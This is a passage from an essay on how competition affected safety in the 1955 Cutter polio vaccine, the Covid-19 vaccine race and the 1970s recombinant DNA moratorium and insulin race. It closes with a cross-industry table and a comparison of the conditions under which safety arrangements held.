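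Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, counted 204 cases linked to Cutter's vaccine by late October, of which 158 involved paralysis and 11 were fatal. Of the patients, 79 had received the vaccine, and the other 125 were relatives or neighbours who had caught the virus from a vaccinated child. The worst two batches, both used in Idaho, caused 67 cases from 44,000 injections. Later totals differ somewhat. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives 164 people with severe paralysis and ten deaths, while Offit gives 200 people with severe paralysis, ten deaths and 70,000 people with a mild form of the disease.

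The accident also hurt Cutter's rivals, because on 7 May Scheele recommended stopping all polio vaccinations. Government scientists then inspected the factories one by one, and released vaccine from Parke Davis and Eli Lilly about a week later. At the end of May all six companies accepted stricter rules, which required them to test larger samples, at more stages, and again after bottling. The government moved vaccine regulation out of a research institute into a new Division of Biologics Standards, with more staff, and stationed a scientist at each company's plant. These common minimum standards seem to have worked. By November, Langmuir and colleagues had found no sign of a dangerous batch among those released under the new rules.

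The halt also harmed children by delaying their vaccination. By late August about 6.5 million had received the vaccine, instead of the 20 million planned. In New York State that season, polio paralysed 4 in 100,000 vaccinated children and 21 in 100,000 unvaccinated ones. If the vaccine had protected the other 13.5 million children equally well, it would have prevented about 2,300 cases of paralysis, roughly fourteen times as many as Cutter's vaccine caused. This figure is very rough, because polio varied from state to state and the makers might never have produced enough vaccine for 20 million children. But it suggests that officials had good reason to hurry in April, and that a short delay to finish the government's own tests would have been worthwhile mainly because it might have prevented a longer one.

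### Liability without negligence

Two children who caught polio from the vaccine sued Cutter with their parents. The jury found that the company had not been negligent. All the makers had struggled to kill the virus, and Cutter had followed the official rules. But the jury also decided that selling the vaccine implied a promise that it was fit for use, and that Cutter had broken that promise. The jury awarded the families $147,300.

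Cutter appealed, arguing that such liability would slow the development of new medicines. In *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* (1960), the California District Court of Appeal gave this argument little weight, because the only promise at issue was that a vaccine would not cause the disease it was supposed to prevent. The court upheld the awards.

If the jury was right that Cutter had done what anyone could reasonably expect in 1955, liability could hardly have made the company more careful. It could give later makers a reason to look for faults beyond those the rules required them to check for. But Offit, who helped invent a vaccine, thinks the ruling did far more harm than good, because later juries held companies liable for injuries their products had not caused. Treanor agrees that liability without negligence nearly destroyed the American vaccine industry. A vaccine maker receives only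 a small part of the benefit when people stay healthy, so it may quit the market if it has to pay for every injury. In 1986 Congress created a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates people injured by childhood vaccines without a lawsuit against the maker.

### Eleven months to a Covid-19 vaccine

In 2020, vaccine makers were racing each other as well as the disease. Being first was extremely valuable, and Pfizer sold almost $37 billion of its vaccine in 2021. American law also shielded the makers of Covid-19 vaccines from nearly all lawsuits, except those alleging wilful misconduct. In the two-maker example, a large prize and little liability lead both makers to rush.

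Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech on 2 December, less than 11 months later. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, set by the mumps vaccine in the 1960s.

| Vaccine | People in the main trials | Main trial began | First authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
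| Pfizer-BioNTech | about 43,500 | July 2020 | Britain, 2 December 2020 |
| Moderna | about 30,400 | July 2020 | United States, 18 December 2020 |
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | about 23,800 | May 2020 | Britain, 30 December 2020 |
| Sputnik V | about 22,000 | September 2020 | Russia, 11 August 2020 |

A vaccine normally goes through three stages of trials. The first tests safety and dose in a few dozen people, the second involves hundreds, and the third compares the vaccine with a placebo in thousands or tens of thousands. Companies usually stop after each stage to study the results and decide whether to pay for the next. They build a large factory only when they expect to sell the vaccine, and they send the regulator the whole file at the end.

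In 2020 the Western companies kept all three stages but overlapped them. Pfizer and BioNTech tried several versions of their vaccine at once and ran the second and third stages as a single trial. Moderna began its final trial while still following volunteers from the second. European regulators read the results as they arrived. Companies made millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

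Overlapping the stages of vaccine development put money at risk rather than volunteers, as long as early safety data came in before the large trials began. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion and its vaccine has a one in four chance of success. Building it early wastes $750 million on average. Few companies would accept that loss to start selling six months sooner, but it is worthwhile for a government whose economy is losing far more than that every week.

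The American government's programme, Operation Warp Speed, spent more than $10 billion on several vaccines, expecting some to fail. It gave Moderna almost $1 billion for development and ordered 100 million doses for another $1.5 billion. Pfizer refused American development money but had an order worth $1.95 billion, payable only if the vaccine won authorisation. Germany gave BioNTech up to €375 million. Merck dropped both of its vaccines in January 2021 after weak early results.

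The Foundation had taken the same kind of financial risk in 1954, when it ordered polio vaccine before the trial results were known. But in 1955, unlike in 2020, officials also relaxed the checks on each batch once the trial was over.

### How much of the speed came from earlier research

Earlier research eliminated most of the wait before the first injection. Moderna settled its vaccine's design two days after the virus's genetic sequence was published and injected the first volunteer on 16 March. For the related SARS virus in 2003, American government scientists took about 20 months to go from sequence to first trial. Since then, researchers had learned to alter messenger RNA, the genetic instructions in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, so that the body would tolerate it, and to wrap it in tiny drops of fat. The Oxford scientists had already tested their method on another coronavirus.

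Part of this knowledge came from a failed vaccine against RSV, a virus that infects infants' lungs. *Exploring the Development of Vaccine Platforms* describes a small 1965 trial of a killed RSV vaccine in which about 65% of the vaccinated children caught the virus, and 80% of those went to hospital, because the vaccine had made the illness worse. Decades later, scientists studying RSV learned to hold one of its proteins in the shape that produces the best immunity, and they used the same approach on the coronavirus. The RSV trial was also a strong argument against skipping the last stage of testing in 2020, since only a trial with many infections could show that a Covid-19 vaccine did not make the illness worse.

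After the first injections, money and procedure mattered more, and they are hard to separate. Overlapping two stages is a change of procedure, but a company can afford it only if somebody covers the loss when the earlier stage fails. The epidemic also shortened the trials, because a vaccine trial cannot end until enough volunteers fall ill, and by the autumn the virus was spreading fast. Pfizer's final analysis used 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group, and found the vaccine about 95% effective. With fewer infections, the same trial might have taken much longer, regardless of how much money was spent.

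### Pressure before an election

President Trump faced an election on 3 November 2020 and repeatedly suggested that a vaccine might be ready by then. In August he accused people at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, of trying to delay it until after the vote. The agency's head, Stephen Hahn, said he might authorise a vaccine before its final trial ended, but that politics would play no part in the decision. In polls, the share of Americans willing to be vaccinated fell from about two-thirds in July to half in September.

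On 8 September the chief executives of nine competing companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, published a joint pledge to apply for approval only after a final-stage trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. The trial had to be designed to satisfy regulators such as the FDA. The pledge added little to what the FDA normally required. It also set no penalty for companies that broke it, like the voluntary pledges that AI companies have made since.

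The pledge mattered because the FDA was under pressure to require less. A government cannot easily authorise a vaccine if its maker will not apply. Since most of the leading Western companies had signed, each could wait without falling far behind its rivals. Keeping the promise also served their own interests, because a distrusted vaccine would be hard to sell and a bad one could discredit the rest, as Cutter's had. Nobody knows whether the pledge would have survived a harder test, such as one company having promising early results in October while the others were months behind.

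In early October the FDA set a stronger rule of its own. It told companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose, because serious reactions to earlier vaccines had usually appeared within about six weeks. The White House had held up this guidance, so the agency put the requirement in papers for a public meeting of its outside advisers. The White House stopped blocking it the same day, and Trump called the rule a "political hit job". The rule meant that no company could apply before the election. Pfizer applied on 20 November and received authorisation three weeks later.

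Some critics thought that even this was too slow when Covid-19 was killing well over a thousand Americans a day. Their argument has merit, and the New York polio figures also support it. But the first doses were scarce, so authorising the vaccine a few weeks earlier would have protected relatively few people, and many others might have refused it if the authorisation had looked political.

The companies could not look at the results early either. During a trial, only an independent board of doctors and statisticians sees which volunteers received the vaccine, and it can recommend stopping the trial if it finds harm. Pfizer had planned for its board to review the results after 32 cases of Covid-19, but dropped this review after discussions with the FDA. The first analysis included 94 cases, and Pfizer announced the result six days after the election.

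AstraZeneca had meanwhile shown that a leading company could pause its trials. On 6 September it stopped them worldwide because a British volunteer had developed symptoms of an inflamed spinal cord. Reviewers could not show that the vaccine was responsible. The British trial restarted after six days, but the FDA kept the American one closed for almost seven weeks, while Pfizer and Moderna kept recruiting. Johnson & Johnson also paused its trial for 11 days in October over an unexplained illness. The two companies that paused were following rules that also applied to their rivals, so stopping was routine and did not depend on an executive's courage.

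The monitoring board for the American AstraZeneca trial intervened again in March 2021, complaining that the company had used outdated figures when it announced that its vaccine was 79% effective. AstraZeneca published a corrected figure of 76% within days. The difference was small, but the episode shows the value of outside reviewers who have seen the data and are free to object.

### Sputnik V

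Russia authorised its vaccine on 11 August 2020, before the final trial had begun. The Gamaleya Institute, a state laboratory in Moscow, had tested it on 76 people. President Putin announced the approval and said that one of his daughters had taken the vaccine. Its backers named it Sputnik V after the first satellite, so they evidently saw vaccine development as a race for prestige.

The final trial began in September. In February 2021 its organisers reported in The Lancet, a leading medical journal, that the vaccine was 91.6% effective, with 16 cases among the vaccinated volunteers and 62 in the much smaller placebo group. By these figures the gamble had succeeded, but outside scientists found inconsistencies in the published numbers, and the developers did not release the full data that might have explained them.

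Regulators also raised concerns about manufacturing. In April 2021 Slovakia's regulator said that the Sputnik V doses it had received did not match the vaccine described in The Lancet, and Brazil's regulator refused imports, partly because it feared that a virus used in the vaccine could still multiply. The Russian side denied both charges. The charges resemble the Cutter problem, because good trial results may not hold for doses that a factory makes differently. The World Health Organization never approved Sputnik V.

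Being first to approve a vaccine did not get Russians vaccinated sooner either. By July 2021 fewer than one in five had received a dose of any vaccine, compared with more than half of Americans. Many Russians distrusted the government and vaccines in general before the pandemic, so the early approval cannot explain the whole gap, but it gave doubters a good argument.

### Side effects that the trials missed

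Several rare side effects appeared only after millions of people had been vaccinated. In March 2021 European doctors linked AstraZeneca's vaccine to a kind of blood clot that was sometimes fatal and affected roughly one in 50,000 to 100,000 people who received it. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines occasionally caused heart inflammation, usually mild and mostly in young men. Among boys of 16 and 17, the rate was about one in 10,000 after a second Pfizer dose.

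The trials were too small to reliably reveal the clots. Longer trials would probably not have helped, because the clots usually appeared within a month of the injection. If a side effect strikes one person in 100,000, a trial that vaccinates 20,000 people has only an 18% chance of including even one case. For a 95% chance, it would have to vaccinate about 300,000 people, more than ten times as many as any trial in the table. The hurry did increase the number of people exposed before anyone noticed the clots, because governments were vaccinating millions each week.

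Finding such effects therefore depended on the kind of surveillance that the United States had started because of Cutter. In April 2021 American officials paused use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which used a method similar to AstraZeneca's, after learning of six clotting cases. Six polio cases had triggered the 1955 recall, but about 400,000 people had received Cutter's vaccine, compared with nearly seven million for Johnson & Johnson's. The pause lasted ten days, and in May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take another.

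## Gene splicing, the 1974 pause and the race to make insulin

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism, join it to a small ring of DNA called a plasmid, and put the combined molecule, known as recombinant DNA, into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the foreign gene every time it divides, and may make the protein the gene encodes. In 1974 these biologists stopped some of their own experiments before any accident had happened, whereas most of the safety rules for reactors, airliners and vaccines followed an accident.

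### A pause before any accident

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught on the course, worried that the altered bacteria might spread harmful genes, because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. He telephoned Berg, who dropped the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco had found a much easier way to splice genes. They and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, used it to copy frog DNA in bacteria. The new method meant that other laboratories could soon do the kind of experiment Mertz had planned.

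In July 1974 eleven scientists, including Berg, Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. In their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), they admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up rules.

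Time's *Doomsday* compares the 1974 request for a pause to one in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic research that Germany might use. Many biologists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. Cook-Deegan knows of no violation either, according to *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, his paper for a federal bioethics commission.

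The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 Berg and his fellow organisers brought about 150 people, 16 of them reporters, to the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end it. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with suitable barriers in place.

### Matching the barrier to the danger

The organisers' report, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), sorted experiments by estimated risk and proposed four levels of containment.

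| Level | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Small hazards that scientists can assess accurately | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | New organisms that are unlikely to be more harmful than the old ones | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate | Organisms that might cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, low air pressure to keep germs in, and weakened bacteria |
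| High | Organisms that might cause severe harm | Airlocks, showers on the way out, treated air and waste, and thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the plan. Biologists at the meeting realised that they could breed strains of *E. coli* that would die outside the laboratory, and plasmids that would not pass to other bacteria. If a spill released a million bacteria and one in 100 million could survive outside, the chance that any survived would be about 1%, even though the physical barrier had failed completely.

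Some experiments remained off limits, including splicing DNA from highly dangerous germs and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that made a harmful product. But Berg and his co-organisers wanted the rules to be strictest at the start and expected to revise them as scientists learned more.

The NIH's new advisory committee adopted the Asilomar proposals as interim rules on the day the conference ended, and full guidelines followed in June 1976. They graded laboratories from P1 to P4 and graded bacteria and plasmids separately. A researcher could not use a new plasmid until the NIH had certified it.

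### Why scientists complied

People who want to pause AI development often cite the 1974 pause, but it was unusually easy to keep. Few laboratories could splice genes, and leaders of the field had signed the letter, so a scientist who waited had little reason to fear that those leaders would pull ahead. The vaccine makers' pledge of 2020 had the same advantage. The 1974 pause was also short. Cook-Deegan compares it to a motor race in which drivers "hold position for a few laps under the caution flag".

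He thinks scientists complied at first because they were worried about the hazard, and later also because a breach might turn the public against their research. Anyone who needed NIH grants had another reason to comply. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School called the dangers "imaginary", but nobody in his laboratory reported that he had broken the rules. When the NIH was found not to have a required document for his experiments, he lost the use of his gene-splicing grants for five months, until investigators cleared him. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without proper approval. He had to resign as head of his department and lost several grants.

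Scientists also wanted to avoid a stricter law. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard, stopped gene splicing there in 1976 and allowed it again early the next year. By March 1977 Congress had two bills to regulate the research, and 14 more followed over the next few years. The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, was trying to keep the rules flexible, and biologists who disliked his committee could expect stricter rules from Congress.

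### The San Francisco group breaks the rules

The race to isolate the insulin gene and copy it in bacteria tested whether scientists would still accept limits when the prize was much larger. In the mid-1970s, people with diabetes depended on insulin from animals, and experts predicted a shortage. Graulich's review of Stephen Hall's 1987 book *Invisible Frontiers* says the prediction was wrong. But like the missile gap, it helped start a real race. According to Genentech's *Cloning Insulin*, Eli Lilly, the main American insulin producer, signed contracts with competing institutions.

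Hall interviewed scores of the people involved, and his book is the main history of the race. It follows three groups. Walter Gilbert led one at Harvard, and William Rutter and Howard Goodman led another at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The third worked for Genentech, a tiny company that Boyer had founded in 1976 with the investor Robert Swanson.

The UCSF group wanted to use pBR322, a new plasmid from Boyer's laboratory. It was easier to work with than the certified plasmids, and its designers thought it less likely to spread between bacteria. In mid-January 1977 the NIH's committee approved it provisionally, but the director still had to certify it. Boyer phoned his laboratory with the news, and a colleague there told Axel Ullrich, a young German researcher in Goodman's group. Ullrich did not realise that approval and certification were different, and started work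 with the plasmid.

He and others learned of the mistake on 4 February. They made no new clones but kept growing and examining the ones they had until at least 3 March. By then Ullrich had confirmed that he had the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned. The university's safety committee later found "no satisfactory explanation" for the delay in stopping. Rutter telephoned the NIH's deputy director, and they agreed that the group would destroy the clones and make no formal report. Ullrich did so and repeated the work with another plasmid, which the NIH certified on 18 April. Three weeks later the group submitted its paper.

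Rutter and Goodman announced their success at a press conference in May without mentioning the breach, which *Science* revealed in September. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how the group had worked so fast under the rules when Harvard's team was taking considerably longer on similar experiments. At Senate hearings in November, Rutter denied that commercial interests had driven the work with the uncertified plasmid. The university and the NIH investigated and took no further action.

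In 1995 the trial judge in a patent lawsuit between the university and Eli Lilly gave a different account, finding that the group had kept purified DNA from the first experiment and published data from it as if the data came from the second. Rutter and Goodman testified that they had destroyed this DNA, but in March 1977 they had sent each other registered letters saying that they were keeping it. Gilbert, their old rival, was the main expert witness against them. He showed that pieces of DNA in the published paper matched pieces from the first experiment. Ullrich himself agreed that one of the matches was very unlikely to be due to chance.

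The judge also found that Rutter "was not candid" with the senators. In the two weeks after Goodman learned of the breach, he talked to both Lilly and Genentech about what they would pay. His notes of a call to Genentech read: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The appeal court, the Federal Circuit, accepted in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997) that the group appeared to have used pBR322, but held that this did not affect the patent. It dismissed as speculation the idea that breaking the rules had helped the university file first. The university lost the case anyway, because its patent described the rat gene, not the human one.

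The breach seems to have endangered nobody. Later tests showed that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest combinations available, and safer than the plasmid the group switched to. The NIH's committee met four times a year while the laboratories worked day and night, so the rules kept scientists from using a better tool for a few months. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, quotes an observer in Boyer's laboratory who thought it "seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

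The silence about the breach is more worrying than the experiment itself. Cook-Deegan thinks Congress might have passed a much stricter law if the breach had become public in the spring of 1977. The threat of a law therefore gave scientists a reason to obey the rules, but it also gave those who broke them a reason to hide it, which would have been stronger if the breach had been more dangerous.

### Harvard goes abroad and Genentech makes its own gene

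The rules required a P4 laboratory, the most secure kind, for cloning the natural human gene. Gilbert's Harvard group went abroad to comply with this rule rather than escape it, taking its experiment to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site. According to Yi, the group cloned only rat genes there.

Boyer had seen the rules disrupt other projects and did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. Genentech instead hired two chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, to build an insulin gene from chemicals. The strict rules applied to natural DNA from animals and viruses, so a synthetic gene avoided them. Riggs later said the controversy over gene splicing "actually influenced a change in the plan". The team first tested the method on a smaller hormone, somatostatin, in 1977. In September 1978 Genentech announced that its bacteria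 had made human insulin, and Lilly signed a contract with the company.

This loophole made sense because a random piece of animal DNA might contain a hidden virus, whereas chemists knew exactly what they had put into a synthetic gene. The Asilomar statement had already recommended lighter containment for purified DNA with a known, harmless function. Because the rules slowed down the riskier method, a company could get ahead by choosing the safer one, unlike in the two-maker example, where a company loses ground by being careful. Yi argues that without Asilomar, somebody else might have won the race.

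### Companies outside the rules

The NIH could enforce its guidelines only on institutions that took its money. Critics pointed out this gap at a public hearing in 1976. The bills in Congress would have closed it, but none became law. Private laboratories generally followed the guidelines anyway. Genentech's early work took place in Boyer's university laboratory, so it was within the NIH's reach. Companies also had reason to comply, because an open breach would have strengthened the case for a law.

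Stanford also offered to control the use of gene splicing through a patent. It had applied for one in November 1974, during the moratorium, naming Cohen and Boyer as the inventors. Both had signed the letter asking others to wait. When colleagues objected, Cohen said that Stanford would let companies use the method only if they followed the NIH's rules. Yi finds little evidence that this condition did much to control the technology.

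Pressure for a law faded as scientists came to see the danger as small. They found that different kinds of bacteria exchange genes in nature. They also found that animal genes contain interruptions, called introns, which bacteria cannot remove, so a stray animal gene would seldom work in a bacterium. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in late 1978.

*Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) reports that the insulin project began before there were federal guidelines for growing genetically engineered bacteria on a large scale. Regulators approved the insulin in 1982, and it was the first medical product of gene splicing to reach the market.

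### Sensible caution or a costly scare?

Cook-Deegan calls the guidelines a remarkable success because most scientists respected them and the NIH changed them as knowledge grew. Another view is that scientists held up valuable research for years over a danger that hardly existed. Even in 1975, some thought the burden was unfair. Stanley Falkow, an expert on bacteria, complained that virologists had dominated the discussion and that the strictest bans fell on people who worked with microorganisms.

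The lack of accidents doesn't settle whether the danger was small, because the experiments that worried people most were off limits and the rest took place behind barriers. The discoveries about introns and natural gene exchange are better evidence that it was. But scientists made or accepted most of them after 1974, so a short pause was reasonable while they investigated. The guidelines that followed are harder to defend in every detail, as the story of pBR322 shows. Still, any delay to insulin probably did much less harm than the halt to polio vaccination in 1955, since patients already had animal insulin and the predicted shortage never came.

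The people who had been careful first were among those who lost out. Mertz gave up her experiment in 1971, and others then developed the method and patented it. Neither she nor Morrow received legal recognition as an inventor, although Morrow was the first author of the paper on frog DNA.

Critics also object that the scientists decided too much by themselves. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the Asilomar meeting by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss who would control the technology, but did not. In 1976 Roy Curtiss, a scientist in the field, warned the NIH that researchers had a stake in the rules they were writing, and urged it to consult a wider range of people.

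This conflict of interest could easily have produced weak rules, but the scientists were stricter about accidental infection than later evidence justified. Leaving others out therefore probably did little harm to safety. Its larger effect was to keep ownership and profit off the agenda, the issues that most divided biologists by the end of the decade.

### The appeal against mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists issued another warning, this time against making mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make. Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and living things mostly use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not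 be able to attack it either.

The mirror-life appeal, which also appeared in *Science*, went further than the 1974 letter. Berg and his colleagues had asked for a pause until they could find safe ways to work, and then relied on bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The new appeal warned that such weaknesses might not contain a mirror bacterium, and it opposed building one unless strong new evidence showed that the organism would be safe.

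Mirror life is in some ways an easier case than gene splicing, because nobody is close to making a mirror organism and no obvious product like insulin requires a living one. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes the field as still in its infancy and reports that scientists in many countries have taken up the question. But no single funder has the power over this work that the NIH had over American gene splicing. Scientists also cannot release a few mirror bacteria to see whether they spread, because a bad result might be impossible to undo.

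Agreement that mirror life should not be created has not settled where research should stop. *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone" agrees that creating it would be a very bad idea. But individual mirror molecules might make useful medicines, and learning to build more of them could bring a mirror cell closer. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists are pushing to ban or heavily restrict the research. In October 2026, *The Economist* was still calling for limits before the technology exists, according to the Russian news site Life.ru (2026).

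## What the historical cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares the main cases. The last column gives the number of years from the first serious accident until the same hazard was under control. Several of these figures are rough judgements.

| Case | Prize | What was cut | Who knew beforehand | Harm | Response | Years until it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter polio vaccine, 1955 | A vaccine before summer | Government tests of each batch | A government scientist and her superior | About 10 deaths, 160 to 200 people paralysed | Stricter rules for every maker | Under 1 |
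| Windscale fire, 1957 | A hydrogen bomb before a test ban | Cooling fins, time to refit instruments | Some technical staff | Perhaps 100 cancer deaths | A licensing law that exempted the site | 13 to 40 |
| Bombers with nuclear weapons, 1961–68 | Surviving a surprise attack | Repair of older bombs | Engineers, after the first crash | Plutonium on farmland and sea ice | End of the flights, safer new bombs | 7 for the flights, at least 29 for older bombs |
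| Apollo 1, 1967 | First on the Moon | Required checks | The crew, a contractor and the spacecraft's manager | 3 deaths | Redesigned capsule | Under 2 |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | A success before May Day | Another uncrewed flight | Three senior men, but not about the parachute | 1 death | Redesigned parachute container | 1.5 |
| DC-10 door, 1972 and 1974 | Sales against the TriStar | A safe lock | Maker, supplier and regulator | 346 deaths | Advice to airlines, then binding rules | 3 |
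| Three Mile Island, 1979 | The reactor market | Experience with mid-sized plants | An engineer at the maker | Half the core melted, tiny radiation doses | Tighter regulation and industry peer review | About 10 |
| Challenger, 1986 | Funding tied to the launch schedule | Limits on seal damage | The contractor's engineers | 7 deaths | A new safety office | Not by 2003 |
| ValuJet, 1996 | Fast growth | Supervision of contractors | FAA staff and accident investigators | 110 deaths | The airline stopped flying and returned smaller | Under 1 for the airline |
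| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Sales against the A320neo | A second sensor, simulator training | Several engineers, each in part | 346 deaths | Grounding and a new law | 2 for the software |
| Covid-19 vaccines, 2020 | Sales and prestige | In Russia, the final trial before approval | Nobody, for the rare side effects | Rare side effects, some fatal | Trial rules, pauses, surveillance | Mostly in force beforehand |
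| Gene splicing, 1974–77 | Scientific credit, then insulin | One group's wait for certification | The scientists themselves | None known | A moratorium, then guidelines | Before any accident |

### Patterns and exceptions

In eight of the ten accidents in the table, someone had warned of the danger, or a closely related one, beforehand. The exceptions are the Soyuz 1 parachute and the first bomber crash. In 1966, for example, the Apollo 1 crew told the spacecraft's programme manager, Joseph Shea, they were worried about flammable material in the cabin, and Hilliard Paige of General Electric wrote to him about the danger of fire in pure oxygen. Shea ordered the material removed, but the cabin still contained a lot of it when the fire started. Usually, the warnings weren't passed on from one organisation or department to another. Convair never sent its engineer's memo to McDonnell Douglas,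 and the head of the government's vaccine laboratory never told the licensing committee about the paralysed monkeys.

But investigators look for warnings mainly after an accident, which makes warnings seem more reliable than they are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 risky projects end in an accident, and that someone warned about 45 of those 50. If someone also warned about half of the 950 projects that had no accident, only 45 of the 520 projects with warnings, about 9%, had an accident. Managers should still take a warning seriously, because that is nearly twice the overall rate of 5%. But a manager who ignores one will usually see no accident, and may then ignore the next.

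The first response was often weak or informal, especially when nobody had died. The near miss over Windsor led to a telephone agreement, and the one at Davis-Besse led to a memo that nobody acted on. Even after the deaths in the first MAX crash, pilots received instructions that did not name the system responsible. The clearest exception is the polio vaccine, which officials recalled within a day of learning of six cases. They could see which company's product was to blame, and the harm was growing daily.

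Most lasting rules came after deaths, but not all. Biologists paused gene splicing before any accident, and the Pentagon set its one-in-a-million standard for nuclear weapons without there having been an accidental nuclear explosion. Congress separated nuclear regulation from promotion five years before Three Mile Island, an accident that killed nobody but changed the industry more than most fatal accidents did. Reform after deaths was not always enough, either. NASA created a new safety office after seven people died on Challenger, but it still lost Columbia.

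Organisations that promoted a technology were usually poor at regulating it. The AEC neglected safety research, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and Britain exempted its Atomic Energy Authority from the law passed after the Authority's own accident. Similarly, in offshore oil, the American Petroleum Institute both lobbied for the industry and wrote its safety standards. Petroleum News reports that the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster thought the lobbying had compromised the standards.

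Separating regulation from promotion was not enough, though. The NRC was four years old at the time of Three Mile Island and had inherited most of its staff from the AEC. The NIH both funded gene splicing and wrote its safety rules, yet those rules were stricter than later evidence justified. Its scientists expected Congress to step in if the rules were too lenient, whereas the AEC's regulators worked for years without such a threat.

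### Four conditions

The safety arrangements that kept working under competition had most of these four features: a rule that bound every rival, someone with the power to stop the work, shared information about dangers, and a penalty for carelessness. American nuclear power had all four by the late 1980s. The NRC's rules covered every reactor and it could close any of them, INPO shared safety lessons among operators, and the shutdown at Peach Bottom showed owners how expensive carelessness could be.

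Regulators as well as courts can impose the cost of a safety failure. American law protected Covid-19 vaccine makers from nearly all lawsuits, but a company whose trial fell short of the FDA's standard could not sell its vaccine. Airlines lose fairly little because investors react mildly to crashes, so binding rules and shared data matter more. The weak point in gene splicing was that a breach could go unreported. The San Francisco group kept quiet about its breach for months, and the arrangement survived partly because the breach was harmless.

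The arrangements that failed usually lacked at least one of the four:

- The repairs to the DC-10's door were only recommendations, so no rule bound the airlines.
- The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 had no means of enforcement, so breaking it cost the Soviet Union little.
- INPO knew that Peach Bottom was badly run but could not close it.
- The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but delegated certification left much of the important information inside Boeing.

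The 2025 collision near Washington fits less well, because authority to stop dangerous work helps only if the people who hold it are willing to use it. The FAA had the data and the power to move the helicopter route but did not use them.

These conditions come from the same cases they are meant to explain, so a case from another industry is a better check. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reviewed BP's record in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011). BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland had three dangerous accidents in 2000, and the company's chief executive told staff that BP would learn from them. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Investigators found that BP had not systematically reviewed its refineries worldwide to make the changes recommended after Grangemouth. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded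 in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11.

At least three of the four conditions were weak. Government regulators let critical decisions on the rig go unchallenged, lessons did not spread even within BP, and early penalties were small. For example, BP paid $290,000 after a corroded pipe flooded a North Sea platform with gas. The commission concluded that the industry would not reduce the risk enough without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone would not be enough.

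The commission suggested a self-policing body and looked to other industries for models. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* explains why INPO would be hard to copy. At the time, 26 companies owned all 104 American reactors, which stayed in one place. There are more oil companies, and their rigs move around. There is often more than one right way to drill a well, and companies worry about revealing their methods. Cooperation between oil executives also raises more antitrust concern than cooperation between regulated power companies. Sharing safety information is therefore easiest where rivals do not compete on the same knowledge.

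The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows how hard it is to fix self-regulation by adding one missing part. King and Lenox had concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions, and from 2005 the programme required outside certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared members with non-members at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect of certification on accidents (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*). Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Members may also have had less room to improve, because they already had fewer accidents before certification, as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found in a study of 2,963 plants (*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*).

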